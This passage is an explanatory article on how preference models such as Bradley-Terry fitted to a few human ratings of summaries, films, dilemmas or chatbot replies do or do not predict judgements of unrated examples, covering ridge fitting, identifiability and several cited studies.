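# Do learned models of what people care about in meaning carry over to examples nobody rated?

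## How semantic priorities are learned from ratings

Semantic priorities are the weights a person gives to different aspects of meaning when judging texts, concepts or options. One reader of a news summary may care most that the figures are right, while another cares more whether it explains why things happened. Few people could state these weights as numbers, so psychologists and AI developers estimate them by collecting ratings or choices and fitting a preference model, which predicts the same people's further ratings or choices. If a few dozen judgements are enough to estimate someone's weights accurately, the model can predict that person's judgements of thousands of examples that nobody has rated. Researchers disagree about how often this works.

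Suppose a rater reads an article and two summaries of it, then picks the summary that better keeps the article's meaning. She does this forty times, with various articles. Each summary is an item, and each pick is a comparison. The same summary can appear in several comparisons, so forty comparisons may involve far fewer than eighty items.

The model takes features as input, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of an item. Some are easy to describe, such as how many of the article's figures a summary keeps. Others are coordinates of an embedding, the long list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text or an image. A single coordinate usually has no meaning that anyone could put into words. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, represent each option with 4,096 numbers, although each participant in their experiments made only 20 choices.

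### From features to a choice

Write $f(a)$ for the features of summary $a$ and $f(b)$ for those of summary $b$. The standard model uses only the difference between them:

$$d = f(a) - f(b)$$

It then gives every feature a weight. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results yields $w \cdot d$, the difference in utility (overall appeal to this rater) between the two summaries. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that number into a probability:

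$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot d}}$$

Suppose a reader judges summaries on three features, figures kept, causes kept, and tone, with weights $w = (1.2, 0.8, 0.1)$. Summary $a$ is one unit better on figures, summary $b$ is one unit better on causes, and their tone is the same, so $d = (1, -1, 0)$. The utility difference is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.60 that she picks $a$. She cares 1.5 times as much about figures as about causes, yet she would still pick $b$ about four times in ten. We can't learn the weight of tone from her pick, because the two summaries have the same tone.

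Doubling all three weights would not change her ranking of any set of summaries, but it would raise the probability here from 0.60 to 0.69. The ratios between the weights represent her priorities, and their overall size reflects how consistently she follows them.

The formula is much older than its use on texts. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In the original version, each player or item $i$ has a single strength $\pi_i$, and $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\pi_i / (\pi_i + \pi_j)$. One justification Hamilton and colleagues collect is that odds should multiply along a chain. If $a$ beats $b$ at two to one and $b$ beats $c$ at three to one, $a$ should beat $c$ at six to one. The Bradley-Terry model follows from this requirement. The main alternative,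 the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one and usually gives very similar fits in practice.

The original version cannot predict anything about an item that nobody has compared, because such an item has no estimated strength. Replacing the logarithm of the strength with $w \cdot f(\text{item})$ makes prediction possible, because even a summary that nobody has compared has features. The analyst must then assume that a summary's appeal is a weighted sum of those features.

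Real choices may not follow the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting then produces the Bradley-Terry model closest to the rater's actual choice probabilities, counting each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data. So two analysts who show the same person different pairs can get different weights, even with unlimited data.

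### Fitting the weights

Nobody observes $w$ directly, so analysts usually estimate it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the rater's actual choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the worked case, the loss is 0.51 if the reader picks $a$ and 0.91 if she picks $b$. A computer adjusts $w$ to minimize the total loss over all comparisons. An analyst can fit each rater separately or fit all raters together to get a group-average model.

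Plain maximum likelihood breaks down when features outnumber comparisons, since there is then almost always some set of weights that reproduces every choice, and the loss keeps falling as those weights grow without limit. The common remedy is a ridge penalty, a cost on large weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \left[ -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma(y_t \, w \cdot d_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 \right]$$

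Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $T$ is the number of comparisons, $y_t$ is $+1$ if the rater chose $a$ in comparison $t$ and $-1$ if she chose $b$, and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to maximum likelihood. A very large $\lambda$ shrinks all the weights towards zero and pushes every prediction towards one half. For values of $\lambda$ in between, a weight moves far from zero only if doing so improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

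The penalty doesn't account for which features are plausible reasons for a choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wanted small classes and the liberal arts, and would ignore that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry fit treats all three differences as equally plausible reasons.

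### Similarity judgements and reward models

The same scheme handles judgements of how close two things are in meaning, with one change: the features of the two items enter as a product. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 to 10. They had six sets of 120 pictures and ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set. Their model of the similarity between pictures $i$ and $j$ was

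$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the network's embedding of picture $i$. They fitted the weights with a ridge penalty. On animals, the unweighted embeddings explained 58% of the variance in the ratings and the weighted ones 84%, on pairs that had played no part in the fitting.

Another common design is the odd-one-out task, in which people see three things and pick the one that fits least. Picking $k$ amounts to saying that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, collected about 1.45 million such judgements on photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and modelled them as

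$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

The exponentials serve the same purpose as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but there are now three possible answers. Zheng and colleagues estimated the features $x_i$ from the judgements instead of taking them from a neural network's embedding, and ended up with 49 per object. An object that appears in no judgement therefore has no features, much as a chess player who has never played has no estimated strength. AI researchers still use this model to map human concepts and compare them with those of language models, for instance in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026).

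A reward model is a preference model that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually so that developers can train the system on the scores. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model reads a prompt and a response, and a small linear layer turns its final internal state into one number. As with the summaries, that layer is a set of weights $w$ on features $f$, but developers normally train the underlying network too, so the features change along with the weights. The loss is again the negative logarithm of $\sigma(\text{score of chosen} - \text{score of rejected})$, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a single score means nothing on its own. Summarisation was among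 the early applications of the method to language, and those raters did much the same task as the reader with her pairs of summaries.

### Training error and held-out error

A model's training error is the share it gets wrong of the judgements used to fit it. Its held-out error is the share it gets wrong of the held-out data, the judgements the analyst kept back for testing. Suppose a model misses one of the reader's thirty training comparisons and four of the ten held-out ones. The training error is 3% and the held-out error is 40%. The 37-point gap is a sign of overfitting, which means the model has fitted accidents of the training data, such as the three times the reader happened to pick the summary with the longer title.

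Setting ten of forty comparisons aside leaves less data for fitting the model, and ten make for a noisy test. Cross-validation gets around this by rotating which data are held out. The analyst divides the data into, for example, five parts, fits the model on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until every part has served once as the test, and averages the errors. At the extreme, each part is a single judgement. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their models this way, predicting each of a participant's 20 choices from the other 19. Cross-validation can also be used to choose $\lambda$, but a $\lambda$ chosen for its good score on some data will look better on those data than on new data. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore chose $\lambda$ on four fifths of the participants and scored it on the rest.

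Overfitting is rarely a problem when a model has few weights and plenty of data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fitted a logistic model with three weights to 1,812 human choices between stretches of behaviour, tested it in ten rotations, and found no sign of overfitting. The model's average loss was 0.548, against 0.693 for giving every choice even odds. A model with thousands of weights relies on the penalty to prevent overfitting, and Peterson and colleagues checked theirs by scrambling the features. The scrambled models never explained more than 1% of the variance in held-out ratings, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the good scores. However, a held-out pair can still contain an item that appeared in the pairs used for fitting, which makes the test easier than one on wholly new examples.

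Some held-out error is also unavoidable, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Zheng and colleagues put the same triplets to at least 20 people each and found that always giving the majority answer would be right 67.3% of the time, which sets the ceiling for the task. Their model reached 63.7% on these triplets, close to that ceiling and well above the 33% expected from guessing.

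### Predicting judgements and recovering weights

An analyst may want to predict the reader's next choice or to know what she cares about. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) defines a separate error for each aim. Prediction error is the probability that the fitted and true weights disagree about which item of a randomly drawn pair is better. Estimation error is the distance between the two sets of weights.

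Different weights can fit the rated comparisons equally well and still disagree about new ones. Suppose all the summaries have the same length limit, so that whichever keeps more figures always keeps correspondingly fewer causes. Every comparison then has a difference proportional to $(1, -1, 0)$, and only the gap between the weights on figures and causes affects the choices. Leaving tone aside, the weights below fit any number of such comparisons equally well, but they disagree when a better writer produces a summary that keeps more figures and more causes than its rival.

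| Weights on figures and causes | Chance of choosing $a$ when it is better on figures, worse on causes | Chance of choosing $a$ when it is better on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 (the true ones) | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Among all weights with a gap of 0.4, the ridge penalty favours the bottom row because it has the smallest sum of squares. So a model could predict the old kind of comparison as well as possible, and its weights would still imply that this reader counts the explanation of causes as a fault.

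Ge and colleagues show that if raters never err, the number of comparisons needed for good predictions grows only in proportion to the number of features. But even with flawless raters, recovering the weights from randomly drawn pairs is impossible for many distributions of pairs. Recovery becomes feasible if the analyst can choose which pairs to ask about. In the summary case, a few pairs that differ only in causes would be enough to determine the weight on causes. When ratings are noisy, prediction is hard too, unless the pairs are well spread out. *One for All* (2022), which fits many users at once, also distinguishes prediction from recovery. Its guarantees for predicting new answers do not bound the error in the recovered parameters, and recovery requires further assumptions.

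How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly for later training to work. A psychologist who wants to say what people value needs the weights themselves, but cannot check them directly because a real person's true weights are unknown. The usual substitute is to invent weights, generate artificial choices from them, fit the model to those choices, and compare the recovered weights with the invented ones. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models the motives behind people's choices, true and recovered values correlated at 0.63 overall for a model with seven parameters.

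Wojtowicz and colleagues take the optimistic view that a few factors drive most preferences in many everyday domains, so a few ratings can yield weights that predict unrated examples. A more sceptical view is that the weights mainly describe the items people rated, which would explain why Peterson and colleagues found that weights learned on pictures of fruit did poorly on animals. The context effects modelled by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Preference learning of latent decision utilities with a human-like model* may also suggest that people weigh things differently depending on which options are in front of them. If so, there are no fixed priorities to recover.

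## The case that a few ratings are enough

The case that a few ratings are enough depends on three assumptions about how people judge things within one domain, such as films or news summaries. First, they care about only a few dimensions, meaning features that people would recognise, like the amount of action in a film. Second, most people care about the same dimensions. Third, someone who gives a lot of weight to action when choosing between two thrillers will give it about as much weight next week when choosing between two films she has never heard of. If all three hold, an analyst can work out the dimensions once and reuse them for everybody, and needs only a few ratings from a newcomer to estimate how much weight that person gives each one.

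A few ratings can reveal a person's priorities when those priorities involve only a few dimensions. Suppose the reader of news summaries never errs and cares only about figures and causes. Her choices then depend only on the balance between her two weights, which can be described by an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Each pick rules out every angle that would have led her to choose the other summary. The first pick leaves a range of 180 degrees. If the analyst chooses each later pair to split the remaining range in half, five picks in total narrow it to about 11 degrees.

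Twenty picks constrain her weights much less when each summary has 4,096 features, because the weights could still change in at least 4,076 independent directions without affecting the fit. With ten features, any change to the weights would affect the fit, provided the twenty pairs differ enough. Real readers make mistakes, so they would need to make more than twenty picks, but having few features still helps.

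### How many dimensions people use

Some of the evidence for low dimensionality comes from an older kind of embedding, which gives each word or phrase 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in news articles. Richie, Zou and Bhatia (2019), in *Distributional semantic representations predict high-level human judgment in seven diverse behavioral domains*, recruited 354 people and assigned each to one domain, such as foods, occupations or consumer brands. Each person rated 200 items on two scales, for example how tasty and how nutritious a food is. A ridge regression fitted to the embeddings and ratings of the other items then predicted each item's average rating. Predicted and actual ratings for these held-out items correlated at 0.77 on average across the fourteen scales.

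Richie and colleagues then compressed the embeddings with principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of items varies most. Reducing each embedding from 300 numbers to 25 components lowered the correlation by only 3 points, and reducing it to 10 lowered the correlation by 7. They conclude that people may be evaluating only a handful of underlying dimensions when they make such judgements. One participant's ratings also correlated at 0.60 with the average of everyone else's, which gives some support to the assumption that priorities are shared.

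However, asking someone to rate how nutritious a food is tells them which aspect to look at, whereas choosing dinner requires weighing several aspects against each other. The models for individual participants, which reached an average correlation of 0.52, also learned from about 199 ratings each, several times more than a few dozen.

AI researchers have used the same technique on choices between chatbot replies. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) computes the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected replies, and treats the principal components of those differences as separate aspects of preference. Other methods learn shared dimensions from many raters' choices, so that a new rater's preferences can be described with only a few weights. However, the components these methods find have no names, and the directions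 in which items vary most may not be the ones people care about.

### Ten dimensions from a language model

Wojtowicz and colleagues get the dimensions from a language model instead. If someone asks a language model to explain a choice, it usually gives the sort of reason a person would give, and their method turns such reasons into directions in the embedding. It has five stages:

1. They draw 100 pairs of options from a collection, for example 100 pairs of films. Some pairs have similar embeddings and others have very different ones, so that the reasons cover both subtle and obvious contrasts.
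2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, writes five reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair. This makes about 1,000 reasons.
3. The model merges the reasons into about fifty themes and condenses those into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. For the experiments, the researchers kept the ten dimensions along which the options varied most.
4. The model compares pairs of options on one dimension at a time, such as which of two films is more suspenseful. Each option gets about thirty comparisons, and the model makes each comparison in both orders to catch inconsistent answers. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into a score for every option on every dimension.
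5. A ridge regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number embedding that best predicts those scores.

The ten dimensions for films include emotional depth, action, humour, suspense and family-friendliness. Those for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition. None of the five stages uses human ratings, so the dimensions represent a language model's estimate of what people care about.

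Stacking the ten directions side by side gives a matrix $V$ with 4,096 rows and ten columns. For each comparison, the method replaces the difference vector $d$ with ten numbers,

$$u = V^\top d$$

and fits the usual logistic model to $w \cdot u$ instead of $w \cdot d$. A participant's twenty choices now have to determine ten weights instead of 4,096. Differences between films that lie outside the ten directions have no effect on the prediction.

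### What twenty choices predicted

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people read everyday moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now, from a pool of 100. Each person made twenty choices, and each choice served once as the test.

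About a third of the participants in each experiment only made choices. For these participants, the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with a random projection, which is ten directions picked at random from the same embedding. Both models have ten weights, so any difference in accuracy comes from which directions they use. The named dimensions were more accurate by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

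The remaining participants also corrected the model. After each choice they saw three of its inferences in words, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". Averaging a participant's answers for each dimension gives a second set of weights, $\bar{w}$, which the researchers rescaled to the size of the weights fitted to choices alone. The final fit adds a penalty for straying from $\bar{w}$:

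$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \left[ -\sum_{t=1}^{20} \log \sigma(y_t \, w \cdot u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2} \lVert w - \bar{w} \rVert^2 \right]$$

A larger $\mu$ means the model puts more weight on what people said about themselves relative to what they chose. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
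| Choices on ten named dimensions | Choices on ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Choices plus inferences affirmed or removed | Choices on ten named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choices plus inferences moved along the scale | Choices on ten named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains in the table are statistically significant, and the small loss on films is not. The gains from the named dimensions are fairly robust to how the penalties are tuned, but those from corrections depend heavily on it. The table uses penalties tuned by cross-validation. With the settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues used during the live experiment, the gains from the named dimensions were 7.3 and 4.6 points, while the gains from corrections shrank to between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Only the largest gain from corrections, for affirming or removing inferences about dilemmas, remained significant.

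To see how quickly the models learn, the researchers refitted them on one to nineteen choices. Performance stayed flat with the random projection but improved steadily with the named dimensions. Corrections helped most when there were few choices, and the models with and without them converged as choices accumulated. This fits the idea that early ratings are valuable when the dimensions are right. But steady improvement, rather than a quick rise to a plateau, suggests that nineteen choices had not yet settled the weights.

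### How strong the evidence is

A random projection is a weak baseline. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average about 0.24% of the variation between options, whereas the named dimensions captured about 15% in both domains. Beating random directions shows that the named dimensions contain useful information. But an analyst without this method would probably fit all 4,096 features with a ridge penalty, and the registered comparison doesn't measure how much better the ten dimensions are than that.

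Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran a harder comparison, against the top ten principal components of the options' embeddings. The named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Ten principal components capture more of the variation than any other ten directions can, roughly 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films, so matching them with dimensions that capture half as much is respectable. It also means that an analyst could predict film choices about as well without a language model. The film result supports using a few directions, whether or not they have a recognisable meaning.

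A gain in percentage points doesn't show how accurate the predictions are overall. The researchers simulated participants who cared strongly about two or three of the ten dimensions and not at all about the rest, then had each of them make twenty noisy choices. Although these participants' priorities were few, stable and made up of the named dimensions, the model predicted only 58.7% of choices on dilemmas and 64.7% on films, against 52.2% and 55.1% for the random projection. Some of the shortfall is noise that no model could predict. Even so, a gain of the size found in the human data is compatible with accuracy not far above chance.

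People's approval of a model was a poor guide to its accuracy. At the end of the session, participants compared two profiles of themselves, one of which used their corrections. On films, the group that affirmed or removed inferences preferred the corrected profile by 1.07 points on a six-point scale, more than twice the same group's preference on dilemmas. Yet their corrections had not improved the film predictions. They also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, on pairs chosen mainly because the two models disagreed. Perhaps people can recognise a description of their taste in films without using it when they choose a film, but a simpler explanation is that they like a profile they have just helped to write.

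The experiments provide little evidence about whether people's choices are stable over time, because each person made all their choices in one sitting. The median session lasted 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films. A film in the held-out pair may also have appeared in one of the other nineteen pairs. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not study whether dimensions found in one domain work in another, and they note that the dimensions may inherit biases from the language model that proposed them.

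They also built dimensions for wines and for chatbot replies but tested neither set on participants. The fifteen dimensions for chatbot replies captured only 6% of the variation in embeddings, about a seventh of what fifteen principal components would capture, and they overlapped much more than the dimensions in the other domains. They may still predict well, since people may ignore most of the ways in which replies differ. But reward models are mostly used on open-ended text, the domain where the method's dimensions look weakest.

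### The 21 categories behind chatbot preferences

Results from a much larger set of choices between chatbot replies seem more encouraging. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. They started with 33,000 public conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which users compared replies from two language models, and kept the 18,319 that were in English and had a single question and a clear winner.

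For each comparison, the researchers showed the language model GPT-4o both replies, told it which one the user had preferred, and asked for the most likely reasons. The answers contained 4,469 distinct labels, such as "conciseness" or "effective hook". GPT-4o then merged similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity appeared in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

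The 89% is the share of the 4,469 labels that fall into those 21 categories. This differs from the usual statistical sense of "variation", which is the share of the differences in people's choices that a model accounts for. Nobody used the 21 categories to predict a choice that GPT-4o hadn't seen, or fitted category weights for any individual. If a user picked a reply because it came first, GPT-4o would still have offered a reason such as clarity, and that reason would have counted towards the 89%.

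To check the reasons GPT-4o had generated, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked fifty raters to each look at twenty of the comparisons and select reasons why the preferred reply had won. The raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. The researchers infer that their categories cover more than 90% of real preferences. But the raters were explaining strangers' choices, so the reasons they found plausible may not be the ones that moved the original users.

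A separate experiment is more relevant to unrated examples. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on half of the comparisons involving a given category, then used another language model to score their replies to the other half. Scores improved significantly for nearly 40% of categories, and training on conciseness shortened replies by 60%. This suggests that a model can learn at least some categories from examples and apply them to new questions.

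The mix of categories also changed with the topic. Users asking about computer science cared about accuracy and clarity and hardly ever about humour, while humour and originality mattered much more in the arts and humanities. One list of dimensions may therefore serve for every topic, with different weights for each. An optimist would treat each topic as a separate domain and collect a few ratings in each.

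### Shared weights in judgements of similarity

Research on similarity offers a cleaner test of whether a few dozen judgements can determine a small set of weights. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the similarity of all 45 pairs of ten animals, and did the same for ten vehicles. The researchers chose twelve named features for each domain, including size, speed and cuteness for animals.

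To place an animal on the size feature, the researchers averaged the differences between the embeddings of three small animals and three large ones, and used the result as a line from small to large. None of these six were among the ten test animals. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each of the twelve features contributed to similarity. They left out one animal at a time, fitted the weights on the 36 pairs without it, and predicted its similarity to each of the other nine.

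The correlation between predictions and ratings reached 0.75 for animals and 0.78 for vehicles, an estimated 90% or so of the agreement ceiling. Learning weights on all 100 numbers in the embedding gave worse predictions, and so did weighting the twelve features equally. Good predictions therefore depended on both having a small set of relevant features and learning how much each one counts. Thirty-six judgements were enough to fit the twelve weights and apply them to an animal left out of the fitting.

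These judgements were unusually clean, though. Each of the 36 was an average over more than forty people, which removes most of the noise in a single person's ratings. Iordan and colleagues had also excluded raters one by one until everyone left correlated at 0.5 or more with the rest of the group. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes people with unusual priorities, so the data could hardly have shown that priorities differ much from person to person.

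The same researchers found that training text that helps predict similarity ratings in one domain can be nearly useless in another. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles about nature correlated at 0.71 with similarity ratings of animals, before any weighting, while embeddings trained on articles about transport correlated at 0.10. Training on all of English Wikipedia, which has nearly thirty times as much text as the nature articles, gave a correlation of 0.15.

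More recent work suggests that such domain-specific weights are shared between people. Zemla and Castro (2025), in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data*, used the semantic fluency task, in which people list as many members of a category as they can in a limited time, here thirty seconds. People tend to name similar things one after another, such as several cats followed by several farm animals, so the order of a list reveals which similarities come to mind. The researchers measured the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two words with the same weighted product that Peterson and colleagues used for photographs, and modelled the chance that word $j$ follows word $i$ as

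$$P(j \text{ after } i) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $k$ runs over all the words that participants gave for the category.

Zemla and Castro fitted a separate set of weights for each of 27 categories, using lists from all but one of 63 participants. They then tested which category's weights made each of the remaining person's lists most probable. The best version of the model identified the right category 40.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. Weights learned from some people therefore carried information about how another person would list items from the same category. The result may overstate this because, as Zemla and Castro point out, the same pair of words could appear in both the training lists and the test list. Many people say "cat" after "dog", for example.

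The weights for most pairs of categories were uncorrelated, apart from a few close relatives such as alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. Unweighted embeddings also usually predicted explicit similarity ratings better than embeddings with the fluency weights. The fluency weights made predictions slightly better for fruit and much worse for vegetables. When listing animals, someone may say "wolf" after "dog" without considering how alike they are, but rate a wolf and an orca as similar after noticing that both hunt in packs. So even an optimist should expect weights to carry over only within one domain and for one kind of question.

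### What should happen with unrated examples

Within those limits, the optimistic view makes testable predictions. Suppose a model fitted to thirty of the reader's picks correctly predicts seven out of ten further picks between summaries that appeared in other pairs during training. It should then do about as well on an item-disjoint split, where neither summary in any test pair appeared in training. A large drop would mean that it had learned about particular summaries and not about her priorities. The weights estimated for her should also be roughly the same when the model is fitted to a different sample of news summaries.

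Accuracy should rise quickly with the first ratings and level off near the limit set by rater agreement once there are a few times as many ratings as dimensions. With ten dimensions, that means a few dozen ratings. If accuracy is still rising after several hundred, either the rater's priorities involve many more dimensions than proponents of this view believe, or the analyst has chosen the wrong ones.

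## The case that the model fits the rated items

Sceptics can grant that the reader of news summaries has a few stable priorities, but doubt that her ratings reveal more about them than the differences among the rated summaries allow. If two features always rise and fall together in the summaries she rates, an analyst can't tell which one she cares about, however many ratings she gives. The fitted model then describes her choices among similar summaries, but its predictions about other kinds depend on the fitting method as much as on her priorities.

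A test on an item-disjoint split, which optimists expect the model to pass, wouldn't settle whether it carries over to unrated examples in general. The two features would still be correlated in new summaries from the same source, so the model would do as well on them as on the old ones. Sceptics expect accuracy to fall on items from other sources.

### Two features that always rise together

Suppose that in every pair the reader sees, the summary that keeps more of the article's figures is also the longer one. If the first number in $d$ stands for figures and the second for length, every comparison has $d = (1, 1)$. One reader might care only about figures, with weights $(2, 0)$, and another only about length, with weights $(0, 2)$. The utility difference is 2 for both, so each picks the longer summary with probability 0.88, and their ratings look alike.

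Then a new writer joins the newspaper and produces summaries that keep more figures in fewer words. Comparing one of these with an older summary gives $d = (1, -1)$, and the two readers now disagree.

| Weights on figures and length | Chance of choosing the summary with more figures, rated pairs | The same, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

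The ridge penalty again favours the bottom row, whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4, so the analyst gets equal weights and a prediction of 0.50 whichever of the two readers made the picks. That prediction would be right for somebody who values figures and length equally, but nothing in the ratings supports it over 0.88 or 0.12.

More ratings of the same kind don't help here, because her choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. The summaries of limited length had the same problem, except that her choices depended only on the difference between the weights.

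Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation causes much of the same problem. Suppose 38 of the reader's forty pairs have $d = (1, 1)$ and two have $d = (1, -1)$. The analyst can learn about the difference between the weights only from those two picks. A reader with weights $(2, 0)$, who doesn't care about length, chooses the summary with more figures both times with probability 0.78. With probability 0.21 she chooses it only once, and maximum likelihood then gives equal weights again.

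### What a set of comparisons can measure

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences, which makes this problem easier to find in real data. Measurable preferences are the features on which the two replies in a pair differ. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which reply people chose. If the two replies in every pair share the same view, whether secular or traditional, the choices can't show which view the raters prefer.

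Their method finds the measurable preferences without looking at any choices. It takes the difference between the embeddings of the two replies and trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each difference as a combination of a few learned features. There are 32 features per dataset, and a typical pair differs on about four. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". After that, the researchers fit a logistic regression to people's choices, holding the difference in word count constant. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

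In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values with a language model. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four replies with deliberately diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. PRISM raters may have cared just as much about practical steps, but they had less opportunity to show it in their comparisons.

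Movva and colleagues then compared the effect of the same feature across datasets. They used a language model to judge which reply showed more of the feature in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Some effects changed sign. Flippant jokes raised a reply's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a set of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic collected. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. Weights learned from one of these datasets would therefore sometimes have the wrong sign when applied to another.

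These reversals have at least two possible causes. The raters are different people, and Reddit users may enjoy jokes more than Anthropic's raters do. The items are different too, and a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be out of place in a reply to someone who wants help. The comparison can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that any one person would weigh jokes differently in the two settings.

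The clearest case of a misleading weight comes from Community Alignment, where replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than other replies of the same length. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability apparently lost because it was irrelevant to what people had asked. The raters may well have cared about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left. Irrelevance and sustainability went together in these replies, much as length and figures do in the summaries, so a reward model trained on these comparisons might mark down a reply about sustainability even when somebody had asked about it.

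A similar problem may affect expressions of doubt. HH-RLHF raters disliked replies that were uncertain or deflected the question, probably because they wanted an answer where one was possible. A model could learn from their choices to avoid all uncertainty, and earlier researchers found that training on HH-RLHF makes language models overconfident. Movva and colleagues caution that their effects are correlations, so a feature may predict raters' choices without being the reason for them.

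One result in the same paper counts against the sceptics. Chatbot Arena users voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. A reward model trained on their votes chose the right reply on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a separate benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of the training comparisons raised the figure to 46.2%. A score so far below chance means that the model's learned penalty for refusals, which developers didn't want, carried over very consistently to questions nobody in the Arena had rated.

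### People choose what they rate

In an experiment, the researcher decides which items people judge. Users of a film or music service mostly decide for themselves, and they don't pick at random. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, explain when this matters. Let $x_{obs}$ be the ratings the analyst has, $x_{mis}$ the ratings that people would have given to everything else, and $r$ the record of which items they rated. The probability of the data is a sum over all possible values of the missing ratings:

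$$P(r, x_{obs}) = \sum_{x_{mis}} P(r \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis}) \, P(x_{obs}, x_{mis})$$

Ratings are "missing at random" if the chance of rating an item doesn't depend on the missing ratings. The first factor is then the same in every term and moves outside the sum, which leaves $P(r \mid x_{obs}) \, P(x_{obs})$. The preference model appears only in the second factor, so an analyst can fit it to the available ratings and ignore how people chose what to rate. The condition fails if people tend not to rate things they dislike. The first factor then stays inside the sum, and ignoring it biases the estimates.

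Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, checked the condition by surveying users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. They found that 64.85% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they would "very often" rate a song they loved, compared with 78% for one they hated and 37% for one they felt neutral about.

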